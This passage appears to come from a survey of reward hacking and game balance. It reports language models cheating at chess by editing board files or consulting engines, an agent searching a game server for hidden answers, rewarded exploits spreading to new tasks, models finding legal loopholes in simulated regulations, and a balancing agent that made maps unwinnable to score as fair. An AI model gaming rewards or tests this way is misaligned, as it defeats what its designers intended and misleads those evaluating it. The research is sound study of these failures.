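By contrast, Artiles and colleagues found no rule violations in the strategy game TextCraft, and no wins that relied on unintended behaviour by the game's engine. They audited the 270 games played by the tournament's top three models and ran automatic checks on all 900 games. If we assume that the audit would have caught every such win and that the games were independent, the true rate for those three models is probably below about 1%.

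The models in TextCraft could only send orders, so they had no files to edit and no chess engine to consult. They also played on symmetric maps against other language models, which gave most of them a reasonable chance of winning honestly. Claude Fable 5.1, which used a chess engine in 30% of games under Valentine's original chess instructions, came second in TextCraft without such an exploit. The models' access probably explains this difference more than their inclinations do. TextCraft's game engine could still have contained bugs that ordinary orders would trigger, like the one in Q*bert, but the audit found no sign that any model won by using one.

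In *CausalGame* (2026), agents were supposed to work out the causes of events in a game by experimenting, but a flaw let them see the scenario's hidden name. The 13 affected models repeated the name in 20% to 62% of their final reports, depending on the model, and stronger models generally did so more often. Access to the name raised survival in the game by an average of 18.5 percentage points. One agent went further and searched the game server's functions until it found the experiment's true settings.

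Repeating a leaked name is less serious than searching the server's settings for the answers. A model might come across the name while working honestly, but reading the settings takes several deliberate steps. Counting both as the same kind of hacking would exaggerate the first and understate the second.

### Does one exploit lead to others?

A model that cheats at chess may have a general tendency to exploit rules, or it may only have learned something about chess tasks. CheatBench's results suggest that cheating at board games is a poor guide to cheating in other work. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games but cheated in every knowledge-work task, and Claude Fable 5.1 showed almost the same pattern. Across the nine models, the correlation between the board-game rate and the average of the other nine categories is about 0.44, which could easily arise by chance with so few models.

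Training experiments are better evidence, because researchers can reward one exploit and then look for others. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study presented in 2026 that trained models in four games, each with a hidden loophole:

- Harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles, so a model could learn to refuse harmful requests only when the style suggested a test.
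- A model answered questions and reported whether its own answers were right, with only occasional audits.
- The reward for a summary depended on how many words it shared with a reference text, whatever its quality.
- A model submitted computer code in a form that also let it change its own score.

Only the last loophole involves altering the game. The others reward a model for using a flawed rule exactly as it stands.

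The self-grading game shows why rare audits fail. Suppose a model earns 1 for reporting that an answer is right and nothing for admitting that it is wrong. If auditors check a fraction *a* of answers and a false report that they catch costs *c*, a false report earns on average

(1 − a) − ac.

This is positive whenever *a* is below 1/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of *c* = 4, lying has a positive expected gain if the auditors check fewer than one answer in five.

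Exploits emerged in nearly all the experiments. In the self-grading and writing-style games, models first found the exploit by chance and then repeated it because it earned a reward, as in the discovery loop described earlier. The exploits they learned carried over to new tasks and helped them find other exploits faster. Student models trained on a cheating teacher's output also cheated more. IBM Research's account gives no rates, so the size of these effects is unclear from it. The researchers had also put a loophole in each game for the models to find.

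Taylor, Chua and colleagues' *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) reports in its subtitle that exploiting harmless tasks leads to worse behaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite it among several studies in which rewarding certain exploits led models to more harmful ones. They also describe it as toy-like and unrealistic, so it is limited evidence about the training of commercial models. Phan and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic result in which agents trained on deliberately vulnerable tasks attacked other organisations' systems in simulated tests to get a higher reward.

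More training does not necessarily remove the habit. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of small grid-based puzzles, each with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safe behaviour. Without any training on the puzzles, leading models often scored well on the reward but badly on safety. Reinforcement learning on smaller models did not correct this. These models were already good enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before they tried the safe one. The earlier calculation with two openings shows the same effect.

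### From game rules to laws

Tax codes and airline contracts also attach rewards and penalties to measurable conditions. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model trained to score well under such rules would find their loopholes. Their test, SocioHack, has 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two come from real regulations, without the amendments that closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those invented systems to fictional worlds.

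The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan. It is not told to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions from a fixed set, works out their effects from a written description and calculates a score. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a patch that forbids it and adds the patch to the rules for the next round.

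The training reward for a plan is

R = η + q.

A plan that violates a patch gets no reward. For a valid plan, η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how the plan ranks in its group. The model is therefore rewarded for finding a new route each time a patch closes the previous one.

Liu, Mou and colleagues compared this training with three ways of searching that left the model's weights unchanged but used the same number of plans. They measured recall, the share of known loopholes that at least one plan exploited:

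| Method | Real regulations | Invented systems | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many plans in one pass | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the real regulations, 90.85% of the trained model's plans matched a known loophole, also the highest figure. But the untrained model found more than half of those loopholes by writing many plans, and training added 7.5 percentage points. In the fictional worlds, training did worse than writing many plans. These results are stronger evidence that current models can find loopholes than that reinforcement learning makes them do so.

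Training on one set of rules carried over to others. A model trained only on the real regulations found more loopholes in the invented and fictional systems than models trained on those systems directly. The best saved version led by more than 15 percentage points on both. A developer should expect a smaller gap, because that version was chosen after seeing the results, but earlier versions also did better than direct training. The transfer may have worked so well because the real regulations had several loopholes each, so the model had to keep searching after one was patched, while an invented system had little left to find once the model had used the planted loophole.

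Liu, Mou and colleagues also tried to stop the behaviour. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring system by up to 20 delayed the model's first loophole but barely changed how many it eventually found. In three high-stakes systems, making the model's plans less varied only reduced recall from 70% to 57%. When asked to review its own plans, the model flagged 37% of the loopholes it had used. Models often refused a direct request for loopholes but almost never refused to maximise a score, even when the resulting plans were much the same.

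### What simulated rules can show

SocioHack's plans comply with the written rules, so they resemble Eurisko's fleet more than the edited chessboard. The main uncertainty is whether they would work outside the simulation, where a written description fixes the effect of every action in advance. In real life, an official might refuse an application, a court might consider a law's purpose, or a company might close an account. Liu, Mou and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of economic damage.

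The model that matched plans to loopholes was reasonably reliable, agreeing with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases. But a broad plan can score highly. In an airline-ticket system, one plan combined "hidden-city" tickets, where a traveller gets off at a connection because the longer trip is cheaper, with advice to compare surcharges, carry only hand luggage and book early. It matched nine of the ten known amendments, though someone who had read a few travel blogs could have written much of it.

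Liu, Mou and colleagues chose all the real regulations in the test because news reports, forums and policy documents had described their loopholes, so the model may have read that material before the experiment began. In one system based on American drug-patent law, the early patches followed a 2003 reform and a 2013 court ruling, and later ones resembled bills that Congress had not yet passed. Those bills were also public, so the later patches need not have involved any foresight. The fictional worlds are a better check on memory. The models still found more than half of the loopholes there, but someone had planted them.

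The 61% figure also doesn't measure how many real rules are exploitable, because every regulation in that group already had a loophole. The simulation scores each plan immediately, whereas a real tax scheme might take years to succeed or fail, which would give a learning system far fewer results to learn from. A more demanding test would use laws whose loopholes became known only after the model's training data ended, and ask specialists to judge the plans without telling them which ones a model had written.

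## Is exploiting a lopsided rule a specification failure or good play?

A traveller who buys a hidden-city ticket, planning to get off at the layover, pays the price the airline asked, yet airlines object and travellers think they have been clever. People disagree in the same way about exploiting the rules of games. Competitive players, philosophers of sport and alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend) have each worked out an answer.

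### Any legal move that wins

The game designer David Sirlin argues in *Playing to Win Overview* that a player who wants to win should use any move that helps, as long as the tournament allows it. He calls people who refuse "scrubs", slang for players who hold themselves back with rules that the game doesn't contain. A scrub might complain about an opponent who throws them five times in a row, or who takes the lead and then does nothing until time runs out. By Sirlin's standard, the fighter that paced until the clock ran out did nothing wrong.

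Sirlin extends this to most bugs. In Street Fighter Alpha 2, a bug lets a player land the game's most powerful attack on a standing opponent who should have had time to block it. Players adopted the trick, learned to interrupt it, and still had an excellent game. How the designers meant the attack to work "doesn't really matter" to him. If expert play leaves only one good strategy, he blames the developer for making a poor game.

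His view has limits. In his answers to readers' questions about *Playing to Win*, he rules out kicking an opponent in the shins, because any reasonable tournament forbids cheating from outside the game. Editing the computer's record of a chessboard would presumably be ruled out for the same reason. In *What Should Be Banned?*, he also accepts a ban on something inside the game if organisers can enforce it, define it exactly and show that it is needed. A ban on staying in one place for three minutes fails the requirement for an exact definition, because players would stay for two minutes and 59 seconds instead.

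Akuma, a secret character in Super Street Fighter II Turbo, met all three conditions. Most other characters could not beat him, and American players banned him almost without debate. Sirlin would also ban a glitch that only player 2 can perform, even a fairly weak one. He is therefore much stricter about advantages available to only one player than about overpowered options that both players can choose.

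Sirlin argues for tolerating those options because players usually find a counter. He puts the proportion at 99%, as a rule of thumb, and advises anyone who thinks a tactic is unbeatable to win some tournaments with it. This argument holds only if the opponents are looking for a counter. A fixed script that loses to pacing once will keep losing to it, so the agent's long winning streak is no evidence that pacing is a strong tactic. Sirlin's argument can therefore be used to defend an agent's play against a fixed opponent as legitimate, but not to establish that the play was good.

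### Rules that have a purpose

Philosophers of sport disagree about whether a game is anything more than its rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) calls the view that a game is only its rules "formalism". The best-known formalist, Bernard Suits, defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". For example, dropping a golf ball into the hole by hand would be easier than using a club, but it wouldn't count as playing golf.

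It follows that nobody can win by cheating. Futility Closet's *Out of Bounds* (2016) quotes a 1967 article in which Suits considers cheating at cards to get the pot. He writes that he would then have "changed my end from winning a game to gaining money". On this view, the language model that rearranged the chess pieces produced a file in which Stockfish was losing, but did not beat Stockfish.

Suits also thinks that playing a game requires a certain attitude toward its rules, so someone who would break them whenever they could get away with it is not really playing, even if the chance never comes. If that is right, a clean record in a game that offers no way to cheat is weak evidence that a language model is really playing. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, broke no rules in TextCraft but sometimes consulted a chess engine when one was available.

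Formalism gives grounds for condemning cheating but not a legal exploit, because it has no standard for judging the rules themselves. Interpretivists think that rules serve an underlying purpose and that officials should interpret them according to that purpose. Their favourite example is from an 1887 baseball game, in which Reddy Mack of Louisville had just crossed home plate when he got in the way of Brooklyn's catcher, which let a teammate score. The rules forbade interference only by base runners, and Mack had stopped being one when he crossed the plate.

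The umpire called the teammate out anyway. Had he followed the rulebook, every player who scored could have stayed to wrestle the catcher, but baseball is supposed to test running, batting, throwing and catching. The league later changed its rules to forbid what Mack did. The example is persuasive because almost everyone agrees on what baseball is for. Critics of interpretivism reply that such purposes are often too vague to settle a real dispute, and that excellence is only one thing people value in sport.

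A third school, conventionalism, looks to the unwritten norms that players share. Sirlin describes one in Japan, where top players mostly avoid a character called Old Sagat, although no rule forbids him. He may not be the best character, but he easily beats about half the others, and the game has more variety without him. An agent trained to win would have no reason to follow this custom, because it is not in the game's code and breaking it does not reduce the agent's reward.

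In *The right way to play a game*, C. Thi Nguyen suggests how players can respect a game's design without deferring to the designer on everything. The rules fix what the game is, much as a novel is a set of words to read in order, but players can make of the experience what they like. He adds that some games are meant for a community whose members keep responding to one another's strategies. An agent that has only played one scripted opponent, however often it has won, has arguably not yet encountered a game of that kind.

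### What the designer wanted

Alignment researchers compare the outcome with what the designer intended. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the same exploit can therefore be good or bad. It shows that a learning algorithm works if the aim is to test the algorithm, but it is a failure if someone wants a robot to stack blocks. They count the training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward, so choosing a poor training opponent would also be a specification mistake.

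The standard example of a bad reward comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on those points, on the assumption that they would reflect how well it raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players.

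In a passage that Mitchell quotes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, Suits uses the word "trifler" for someone who recognises a game's rules but not its goal. The boat was a trifler in the race, though it was an excellent player of the game of collecting points. OpenAI could have removed this particular conflict by rewarding the agent for its finishing position.

That remedy is not available when the agent is already rewarded only for winning, because the reward and the win condition are then the same. Any fault must lie elsewhere. If archers are too cheap, the fault is in the rules. If the script buys only cavalry, the developer chose a poor opponent. Sometimes whether there is a fault depends on how the agent is used. An agent that always buys archers would be useful to a studio that wants to find overpowered units before release, but it would disappoint a customer who bought it as a practice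 partner.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour in *AI Finds A Way*. They put gaming a reward and breaking the intended limits of an environment in separate categories, but say their categories overlap somewhat. In a game the overlap is large, because the opponent is part of the environment and also determines how often the agent gets its reward.

### When one score is a hackable proxy for another

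Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total reward of policy π under two reward functions. The two are hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Suppose an owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards a robot only for the attic. The robot then earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the owner instead rewards the attic and bedroom equally and still gives nothing for the kitchen, the conflict disappears, because a worse result never earns more than a better one.

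Now take two game-playing policies, a specialist trained against one script and a generalist. The developer measures wins against the script but cares about wins against a varied field of opponents. Three invented sets of results show what can happen:

| Case | Specialist: script / field | Generalist: script / field | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counter works only on the script | 95% / 35% | 80% / 60% | Yes |
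| The counter works on most opponents | 95% / 65% | 80% / 60% | No |
| The script loses to everything | 100% / 35% | 100% / 60% | No |

In the first case, a developer who trains against the script and chooses by training score picks the wrong policy, one that does 25 percentage points worse against the field. TextCraft's advice to build strikers probably resembled this case, and its advice to build marauders probably resembled the second.

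The developer could also score policies on a mixture, with a fraction *w* of games against the field. The specialist leads by 15 points against the script and trails by 25 against the field, so it still comes out ahead when

15(1 − w) > 25w,

that is, when *w* is below 37.5%. A few varied opponents added to the test would not be enough to reverse the ranking.

The third case shows a gap in the definition. The scores are not hackable, because the policies get the same training score, but this also means the developer has no reason to expect the better policy. For example, when the tic-tac-toe agent moved first, it could win every game against the script either by filling the bottom row or by following the sounder plan that starts in the centre.

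### Making the definition fit an opponent

Skalse and colleagues compare two rewards in a single environment, but changing the opponent changes the environment. To keep the environment the same, a coin toss can decide whether each game is against the script or a member of the field. The first reward then counts only wins over the script, and the second counts only wins over the field. Each policy's score under either reward is half its win rate against the corresponding opponent, so the ranking in the table stays the same.

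*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) offers a more natural alternative. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two transition models, which give the probabilities of what happens next. The models are exploitable if some policy π scores higher than another policy π′ under one model and lower under the other. The paper is about agents that plan with an imperfect world model, but a fixed opponent also determines a set of transition probabilities, as the earlier averaging formula showed. A developer who trains an agent against a script and releases it against other players has, in effect, used the wrong world model.

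Both works find that conflicts are nearly unavoidable once the set of possible policies is large. If the second case above also included a specialist that resigns one game in ten, that specialist would win 85.5% against the script and 58.5% against the field. It would beat the generalist on the first score and lose to it on the second, making the pair of scores hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes all policies, two scores are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them rates all policies the same.

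For a limited set of policies, they find that a useful proxy can always avoid being hackable without copying the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a detail of that theorem for cases with only two policies. If neither score ties the two policies, the proxy's ranking either matches the true one or reverses it. The paper also shows that the guarantee does not carry over to transition models. Someone choosing a training opponent therefore can't assume that a convenient substitute for the real opponents will rank even a short list of candidate policies safely.

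Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is very strict. Nobody expects training to produce a specialist that resigns at random, so a conflict involving that policy hardly matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also notes that the definition is strict, but still calls it canonical. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we can know two rewards are hackable without knowing whether the trained policy will do well or badly.

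The course of training therefore matters more than whether the proxy and the true score conflict somewhere. Skalse and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the two scores rise together until the true score suddenly collapses. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed to follow a similar pattern in TextCraft. It kept beating the Rush bot in training while its results against other language models got worse.

Researchers who have to label real behaviour often give up on a general definition of reward hacking. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) finds "reasonable ambiguity" about which strategies count and writes a separate definition for each environment. In one environment, reward hacking means expressing an intention to read the code that reveals the correct answer. Such definitions make results easier to reproduce, but writing them still requires deciding what the task was for.

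### What an opponent adds to Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people or algorithms start optimising it. The boat is an example with no opponent. Its targets just happened to be in a bad place, whereas an opponent can adapt its play to trap an agent deliberately.

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes five ways other agents can make an optimising system fail. The first two examples below are his, and the other three come from earlier sections.

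| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several agents together change a system in a way that at least one did not expect | Two pricing programs raised a biology book's price to tens of millions of dollars |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Scientists spend effort competing for grants that could have gone into research |
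| Adversarial optimisation | An opponent seeks out the situations that its victim misjudges | The cyclic attack on KataGo |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent supplies false or selected evidence | A coin player loses on purpose, then exploits the habit this taught |
| Goal co-option | An opponent controls a system that its victim relies on | A language model edits the record of the chessboard |

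Adversarial optimisation is the most relevant to fixed opponents. Suppose a program misjudges one kind of position that comes up by chance in one game in a thousand. Against opponents who don't know about the weakness, the program loses at most 0.1% of games because of it, and ordinary testing may never reveal it. An opponent who can steer half of all games into that position can win that half. Average accuracy is therefore no longer a good measure of the program once an opponent can choose the positions.

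In Manheim's simple model of this, the victim sees only a noisy estimate of how good each option is, and the noise is worse in some situations than in others. The exploiter can see where the estimates are unreliable and picks those situations. He notes that chess engines may do this by learning which openings a particular rival plays worst. Knowing how the victim makes decisions helps the exploiter, so a fixed opponent is an ideal target because the way it decides doesn't change.

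Whether exploiting a lopsided rule counts as a failure depends on whose goal is considered. Manheim defines a multi-agent failure by the harm to the failing agent's own results, so KataGo failed and its adversary did not. But an exploiter can later be exploited itself, as the coin player was after it learned to show heads every time. Training an agent to settle for a good enough score can make it less likely to exploit others, but Manheim notes that this doesn't protect it from an opponent that tries to exploit it.

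### A test for particular cases

Most cases can be settled by asking who set the objective, what a win was supposed to show, and whether the designer would change something after seeing how the agent played.

| Play | Who set the objective | What success was meant to show | What the designer would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat circling in the lagoon | OpenAI, using the game's points | Skill at racing | The reward |
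| Tic-tac-toe agent filling the bottom row | Its developer | Skill at tic-tac-toe | The opponent |
| Eurisko's 1981 fleet | The tournament's organisers | The best fleet under the rules | The rules, as the organisers did |
| AlphaGo's Move 37 | The rules of Go | Skill at Go | Nothing |
| Cyclic attack on KataGo | Researchers looking for weaknesses | That KataGo had one | Nothing in the attacker's training |

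The boat and the tic-tac-toe agent are specification failures. Eurisko's fleet was good play that revealed a weakness in somebody else's rules.

Move 37, from AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, shows why surprise is a poor test of a specification failure. Players learn to make this type of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team in Seoul, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Nobody wanted to change the rules of Go afterwards, and players added the idea to their own games.

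Exploiting a rule isn't wrong just because the designer wants to change it, either. Star City Games' *Yawgmoth's Whimsy #139* quotes Mark Rosewater, a designer of the card game Magic: The Gathering, explaining in 2003 that the company bans cards when they make the game so degenerate that it stops being fun. Such a ban is a judgement about the card, and people who won with it while it was legal keep their wins. Sirlin objects when developers of online games go further and ban players for using legal tactics that the developers didn't intend.

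The second question causes the most trouble because two people can answer it differently about the same game. The pacing fighter is a success if its developers wanted to show that their software can train an agent to beat the built-in opponent, but a failure if they wanted an agent that can fight. The dispute over KataGo's early passes was similar. The researchers were testing a network's robustness, while many Go players took the result as a claim about who was better at Go.

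## How can unfairness be found and removed?

The organisers of the tournament that Eurisko entered changed their rules only after Eurisko had won by exploiting them. Designers can look for such faults earlier by having learned agents play thousands of games and counting how often each side wins.

### Measuring a seat

The simplest test is to have two equally strong agents play each other and count how often each seat wins. Unequal agents also work if they swap seats. Suppose agent A wins 70% of its games when it moves first, and agent B wins 40% when it moves first. The first seat then wins 55% of games on average, and A wins 65%, so the test separates the seat's advantage from A's greater skill.

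Small advantages take many games to detect. If there are no draws and the true rate is near 50%, a win rate measured over *n* games has a 95% margin of error of about 0.98/√n:

| Games | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 2,401 | ±2.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

After 100 games, a result of 52% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42% to 62%. It takes about 2,400 games before a result of 52% rules out 50%. Even then, a seat that truly wins 52% of games will score below 52% in about half of all such tests, so the designer has only an even chance of detecting the advantage. To detect it four times in five, the designer needs

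n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 4,900 games.

Artiles and colleagues report that players in the TextCraft tournament won 444 games from one starting position and 451 from the other, with five draws. These results rule out a large advantage for either position, but not an advantage of two percentage points.

### White's advantage in ten kinds of chess

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, used self-play to compare ordinary chess with nine variants, each with one main rule changed. They trained AlphaZero from scratch on every version. It then played itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. White's score counts a draw as half a win:

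| Version | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Pawns can also step backwards | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Pawns can always move two squares | 56.8% | 54.0% |

In all ten versions, White's advantage shrank and draws became more common when AlphaZero had more time to calculate. Tomašev and colleagues take this as a sign that every version may be a draw under perfect play. If so, White's extra points come entirely from Black's errors. Moving first would still help real players, because it seems to make Black's position harder to play.

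The four versions with the fewest draws also gave White the largest advantage. A designer who wants fewer draws may therefore have to accept less equal chances for the two players. Tomašev and colleagues expected human games to show similar differences but had no human results to test this.

### Measuring an option by forbidding it

Comparing seats can't reveal an overpowered option that both players can use. Counting how often players choose an option can also mislead. Chess players move their knights more often than their kings, but a player who could never move the king would be at a serious disadvantage.

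Jaffe, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play*, proposed forbidding one player from using an option and measuring how far that player's win rate falls. The opponent is unrestricted and knows about the ban, so it can take advantage of it. In the game with overpowered archers, a player who can't buy them would go from winning 50% of games to winning none.

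Jaffe and colleagues tested the idea on an educational card game in which players compete with red, green and blue monster cards. In one version, a player who never used green won 13.5% of games, compared with 7.4% without blue and 7.8% without red. Giving up green lowered the win rate least, so green was too weak.

That game was small enough for a computer to find optimal play. In a larger game, the designer needs capable agents for both sides of every test. *Demonstrating the Feasibility of Automatic Game Balancing* (2016) notes that restricted play also needs expert knowledge of the game and may need a lot of computing power for its simulations.

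The method can miss a problem when two options do the same job. If crossbowmen are exactly as strong as archers, forbidding just one of them does not weaken the player, who can buy the other. The designer would have to forbid both to see how much the game depends on them.

### Searching for balanced rules

Once a designer can measure balance, a program can search for rules that improve it. *RuleSmith* (2026) does this for a small strategy game between an Empire, which has farmers and soldiers, and Nomads, who have fast cavalry. Twelve numbers in the rules, such as damage and unit cost, can vary, which gives about 19 billion possible rule sets. Two language models play 16 to 64 games under each candidate rule set, and an optimiser uses the results to choose the next candidate. Under the default rules, the Empire won 11.3% of games. Under one optimised set, it won 47.6% of 500 games.

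The search's result depends on who is playing. In one run, a larger language model played the Empire and a smaller one played the Nomads, and the search found rules under which the Empire won 52% of games. When the larger model played both sides under those rules, the Empire won 29%. When the models swapped sides, the Empire won 6%. The search had weakened the Empire to compensate for its more skilful player.

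*RuleSmith* counts a game as nearly balanced if each side wins between 45% and 55% of the time. In its larger tests, of 300 or 500 games, the 95% interval for the win rate extends outside that range for every optimised rule set. Most of these tests found no clear imbalance, but none confirmed that the game was balanced.

Mukai, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Balance Break?*, look for the settings at which a game stops being balanced. In their example, a character with adjustable attack power and speed fights a fixed opponent, and the acceptable win rate is 40% to 60%. At some settings, a small change in attack power or speed shifts the win rate abruptly. Their program tries changes in several directions, testing each candidate with a few games and adding more for those near the limits of the acceptable range. It takes smaller steps as it gets closer to a limit.

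Developers can keep the settings this method finds and retest them after every update. This could help with a game like League of Legends, which Mukai and colleagues say gets a balance patch roughly every two weeks. But because the opponent in their example never changes, a setting that passes has been shown to be balanced only against that opponent.

Designers do not always want equal win rates. *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games* (2020) lets the designer specify the pattern of results to aim for, such as a rock-paper-scissors cycle. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that if every strategy succeeds equally often, the choice between them may stop mattering. In *Searching for Balanced 2D Brawler Games*, Shields, Mawhorter and colleagues (2022) built a system that met its written objective even when people played the resulting games, but the players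 did not necessarily have the experience the researchers had hoped for.

### The agent that balanced a game by making it unwinnable

Rupp, Eberhardinger and Eckert (2025), in *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to do the balancing. The game takes place on a map of 36 tiles, where two scripted players search for food and water. A player wins by collecting five units of food or by outliving the other. At each step, the balancing agent can swap two tiles, and the scripts then play the new map 14 times. If *w* is one player's share of the wins, the imbalance *b* and the reward *r* at step *t* are

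b_t = |w_t − 0.5|

r_t = b_(t−1) − b_t + α.

Here α is a bonus for reaching exact balance, and zero otherwise. A swap that takes a player from 10 wins to 8 reduces the imbalance from 0.214 to 0.071, so the reward is 0.143.

*Level the Level* extended the method to players with different abilities. The agent could not change those abilities and had to compensate for them by rearranging the map. The table shows how many of the initially unbalanced maps it balanced, compared with a simple search that made random swaps and undid any that didn't help:

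| Opponent of the standard player | Trained agent | Random swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Identical player | 89.7% | 59.6% |
| Can cross rocks | 80.4% | 46.1% |
| Needs four units of food | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Needs three units of food | 57.9% | 35.2% |
| Acts only every second turn | 56.5% | 24.6% |

Sometimes the trained agent cut both players off from all food. Neither could win, so they won equally often, and the reward formula counted the map as balanced. The formula came from the earlier work and relied on the assumption that every draw was a sign of balance, even when both players lost. This is specification gaming by the agent meant to make the game fair. *Level the Level* does not report how often this happened, so the percentages in the table may include some unwinnable maps.

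*RuleSmith* guards against this with a different score, which its search tries to minimise:

L = |w_E − 0.5| + |w_N − 0.5| + 0.5 w_D.

The three rates are Empire wins, Nomad wins and draws. A game that one side always wins scores 1, and a game that nobody ever wins scores 1.5, the worst possible result. The draw penalty prevents a game that always ends in a draw from being rated as fair, but a game decided by a coin toss would still get a perfect score of 0.

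Testing each map with only 14 games can also make an unfair map look balanced by chance. Suppose one player's true win rate on a map is 65%. Fourteen games will split 7–7 about 11% of the time. If the agent makes eight swaps that leave the true rate at 65%, there is a 60% chance that at least one will appear to balance the map perfectly.

One version of *RuleSmith*'s search had a similar problem. It found rules with a perfect score in the games played during the search, but the Empire won 57.7% of 300 new games. Designers should therefore test the final rules on games that the search did not use.

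### Correcting for unequal seats

If a game's seats are unequal, evaluators can have the players swap them between games. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in six games, including Nim and Kuhn poker. Swapping removes the seat's advantage from the average, but each game remains unfair. It therefore works for a long match between programs, but not for a final decided by one game.

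In card games, evaluators can also replay the same deals. *OpenHoldem* (2020) describes how two poker programs play a set of hands, switch seats, and play again with the same cards in each seat. If one program won a hand only because it held a king, the other gets that king in the replay. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* notes that each pair of hands then counts as one measurement, which halves the number of data points.

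The reduction in luck can more than make up for this. *Seeding for Success* (2025) estimates that replaying deals reduces the variance of a poker result from 0.249 to 0.113, so a comparison needs fewer than half as many games. The players' random choices, such as when to bluff, still add luck. People would remember the cards if they replayed a deal, so human players compete in pairs, with the partners in separate rooms playing opposite sides of the same deals.

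Go corrects for Black's first-move advantage within each game by giving White extra points, called komi, which were 6.5 in the KataGo experiments. Komi removes most of Black's advantage in practice, but the half point prevents ties, so one side must still win under perfect play. If perfect play put Black exactly 7 points ahead on the board, Black would win with a komi of 6.5 and White would win with 7.5. Either komi could still give human players nearly equal chances.

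The pie rule, often used in the board game Hex, has the players balance the game. One player makes the first move, and the other then chooses whether to take it over or reply to it. Suppose the possible first moves would give the player who ends up with them a 70%, 60%, 52% or 35% chance of winning. Without the rule, the first player would choose the 70% move. With the rule, the second player would take over any of the first three moves, leaving the first player with a 30%, 40% or 48% chance, and would reply to the fourth, leaving the first player with 35%. The first player should therefore choose the 52% move.

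The second player has the remaining two-point advantage. The rule works less well if no first move is close to even, and it favours whoever is better at judging first moves. Hex can't end in a draw, so under perfect play every first move either wins or loses, and the second player could always choose the winning side. In practice, the rule relies on players not knowing which side that is.

### Why patching doesn't end the search

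To fix an overpowered option that both players can use, the designer has to change the rules and then look for new problems.

In the educational card game, fixing one fault caused another. The game's power cards changed the numbers on the monster cards. With one power card, a player making random moves won 12% of games against a strong opponent, which Jaffe and colleagues considered too many. A stronger power card reduced this to 3.3% but made the blue monsters too strong. The designers went through about twenty versions before they had one ready for people to test.

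Every patch creates a new game with its own best strategies. Agents trained under the old rules may never have tried an option that the patch made attractive, so the designer needs to retrain them before measuring balance again. *RuleSmith* avoids retraining because its language models read the new rules, but they may overlook the strongest strategies. People beat the larger model in 48 of 60 games, so a nearly even record between two copies of that model doesn't rule out an exploit that a better player would find.

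A patch can also make earlier results out of date. For example, the TextCraft results come from version 1.0.0, so the marauders may not be as strong in the rebalanced version 1.3.2.

If an agent wins because its training opponent has fixed habits, changing the rules may only lead it to exploit different habits. The developer can instead vary the opponents, for example by using a pool of past versions, and reserve others for testing. The test opponents must also play no part in choosing which version to release, because picking the version that does best against them makes them part of the training. In TextCraft, the stronger model that wrote the handbooks never saw the test games, and four of the five test maps were new to the student.

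### How to report a win

A developer who reports that an agent wins should give three sets of results:

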